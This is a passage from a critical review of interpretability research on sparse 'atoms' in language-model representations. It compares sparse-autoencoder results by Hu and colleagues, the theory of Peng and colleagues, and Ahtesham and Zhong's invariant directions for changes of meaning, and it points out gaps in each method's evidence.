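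The researchers also varied the number of entities and the size of the SAE. Good reconstruction required a larger SAE when there were more entities, and they conclude that a larger data set contains more atoms. This is plausible up to a point, but an SAE that memorises its data would also need more units as the data grow. If a model has a fixed number of atoms, the required SAE size should eventually stop growing.

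Later experiments by Hu and colleagues give some reason to suspect memorisation. In one analysis, they looked for the smallest dictionaries that gave an R² and a q* above 99%, and settled on 143,000 to 147,000 units for about 123,000 entities. In another experiment, they trained SAEs with fewer units than vectors (about 220,000 units for 300,000 vectors per layer). The average R² for language models was then 95–97%, even with their best type of SAE.

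The missing test is whether an SAE can reconstruct new entities. If the model itself uses these units, an SAE trained on some names should reconstruct the vectors of unseen names almost as well and with as few active units. If the SAE has memorised its training data, reconstruction should be worse on the unseen names. Training SAEs from several seeds and matching their features would then show whether the directions are reproducible.

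### What the later version adds

Hu and colleagues use an SAE with BiJumpReLU, which activates a unit if its score is above a positive threshold or below a negative one. They argue that a direction and its opposite have the same geometric status, so an SAE should not be restricted to one of them. In Peng and colleagues' theory, strengths are never negative, so two opposite properties would need two atoms.

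BiJumpReLU was compared with four other types of SAE on the same data, using models that included four language models and two image generators. It had the highest average R² and q* in all eight combinations of model and data set. For Gemma2-2B on Wikipedia text, its R² was 97.3%, compared with 94.9% for JumpReLU and 88.7% for top-k. This comparison is fairer than the one with public SAEs, and it is reasonable evidence that two-sided thresholds give short codes with low error.

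Hu and colleagues also tested whether q* is related to meaning. They sampled ten units from each SAE, looked at up to ten inputs that activated each unit, and measured the largest share of those inputs that fit a single concept. SAEs with a higher q* tended to have units with clearer meanings, with a rank correlation of 0.71 across 40 combinations of data, model and SAE type. But sparser SAEs score higher on q*, and their units may also be active on fewer inputs. A unit active on only one input automatically gets a perfect score for meaning, so the correlation could come partly from sparsity.

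Finally, they compared atoms with sememes, the small units of meaning that experts use to describe words in the HowNet knowledge base. Single atoms rarely matched a sememe. For Gemma2-2B, the best atom for each sememe had an average F1 score of 0.31. Combining an average of 62 atoms per sememe from different layers raised this to 0.81. For the sememe "Malawi", just two atoms covered all eight of its entities and also "Kwacha", the country's currency, which HowNet had left out.

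Hu and colleagues conclude that atoms are finer than human concepts and combine to form them. The Malawi example fits this conclusion well, but a combination of 62 atoms is harder to interpret. If each atom is active for only a few entities, a search through all layers can cover almost any list of entities by adding more atoms. Repeating the search with random lists of the same sizes would show how much of the score depends on meaning.

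### Atoms of a change in meaning

The Atom Theory and the theory of Peng and colleagues both break down the representation of a single text. Ahtesham and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Atoms*, instead break down the difference between the representations of two texts. They look for directions along which a representation moves when the meaning changes but not when only the wording changes.

Their data consist of 1,400 starting sentences, each with about 24 paraphrases and 21 versions with a different meaning. For the question "How is battery storage characterized in renewable energy?", one paraphrase begins "What's the deal with battery storage", and one version with a different meaning is about capacitor storage. Subtracting the starting sentence's vector from each variant's vector gives one movement per variant.

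The method learns 256 directions and describes each change of meaning with at most 32 of them, using positive or negative strengths. Training has three goals:

1. The directions should reconstruct the movements caused by changes of meaning.
2. The movements caused by paraphrases should have small dot products with the directions.
3. The directions should be nearly perpendicular and have lengths close to 1.

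A further stage lets the importance of each direction vary with the starting sentence but keeps the directions the same.

To test the result, Ahtesham and Zhong divided the directions' response to a change of meaning by their average response to paraphrases of the same sentence. On variants held out from training, this ratio was between 1.05 and 2.05 for the shared directions in seven language models. It was below 1 for PCA and random directions. Training only on reconstruction gave ratios between 0.58 and 1.02, so good reconstruction alone does not separate meaning from wording. The shared directions' higher ratios are expected because training directly suppressed their response to paraphrases.

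When the researchers held out whole groups of sentences, the separation carried over in six of the seven models, with a ratio above 1. The ratio was 0.96 in the other model. Varying the importance of the directions helped on familiar groups but lowered the ratio on new ones in every model.

The ratios differed widely between kinds of change, which the averages don't show. In four models with detailed results, adding or removing a negation gave ratios from 1.69 to 4.82, while replacing one entity with another gave only 0.49 to 0.58. The directions therefore responded less to a new subject than to a paraphrase. This is a significant weakness for a theory of meaning. It also makes these atoms different from those of Peng and colleagues, whose examples are mostly subjects such as tennis or cheese.

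The evidence for sparsity is also weak. The reconstruction error was about 70% of the length of the movement, so the reconstruction missed roughly half of the squared length. In Llama-3.1-8B, the error kept falling as the limit rose from 4 to 64 directions. The effective number of directions in use rose from 22 at a limit of 32 to 41 at a limit of 64. If each change of meaning involved only a few atoms, both the error and the effective number of directions should level off.

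Ahtesham and Zhong trained each model's directions five times with different seeds. After matching, the average cosine between runs was 0.66 to 0.77, and 24–47% of directions matched with a cosine above 0.9. But all the runs started from the same PCA directions, and they might have agreed less from independent starting points. The shared start probably doesn't fully explain the agreement, because the learned directions ended up far from it, with an average cosine of only about 0.3. The researchers don't claim that the directions are unique.

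They also checked whether the directions affect a model's predictions. Subtracting the active atoms from the vector of a changed sentence moved the model's next-token predictions towards those for the original sentence, reducing the difference by a median of between 7% and 29%. Inactive atoms and shuffled strengths had almost no effect. This shows that the reconstructed movement affects the model's predictions, but not that these particular directions are basic. PCA reconstructs the movements almost as well and might have a similar effect, which the experiment didn't test.

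### Comparing the definitions

| Account | What an atom is | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A member of the only economical dictionary for a model's representations | Exact sparse sums, no near-cancellation among up to 2K directions, and varied combinations of atoms | Equally economical dictionaries that reconstruct the vectors equally well but disagree about common features |
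| Hu and colleagues | A member of a set of nearly perpendicular directions that reconstructs the representations sparsely | Low overlap under the atomic inner product; for recovery by an SAE, also active strengths that are not too unequal | Poor reconstruction of new inputs with a small K, however large the SAE |
| Ahtesham and Zhong | A direction that responds to changes in meaning but not in wording | Separable movements for meaning and wording, and few directions per change | No stronger response to new changes of meaning than to paraphrases, or different directions from independent starts |

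Peng and colleagues' theory makes the strongest claim, because it rules out every other dictionary of the same size and sparsity. The Atom Theory can be refuted only after setting a limit on K, because otherwise any d independent directions satisfy its definition. Invariant atoms are the easiest to test on new sentences, and the results for replaced entities are already evidence that invariant atoms do not cover all kinds of meaning.

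The accounts also disagree about which properties can be atoms. Garg and colleagues treat whether a text is a question as a feature, and Peng and colleagues could count it as an atom. Ahtesham and Zhong treat turning a sentence into a question as a change of wording, so their method suppresses it. Their 256 directions are also fewer than the dimensions of any of the models, so the directions do not involve superposition.

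The definitions could still describe some of the same directions. If each text is a sum of at most K atoms, as Peng and colleagues propose, the difference between two texts is a signed sum of at most 2K of the same atoms. An invariant atom for negation should then match a direction in a large SAE trained on the same layer, or a mixture of a few such directions. Nobody has reported this comparison, which would need only one model and the existing sentence pairs.
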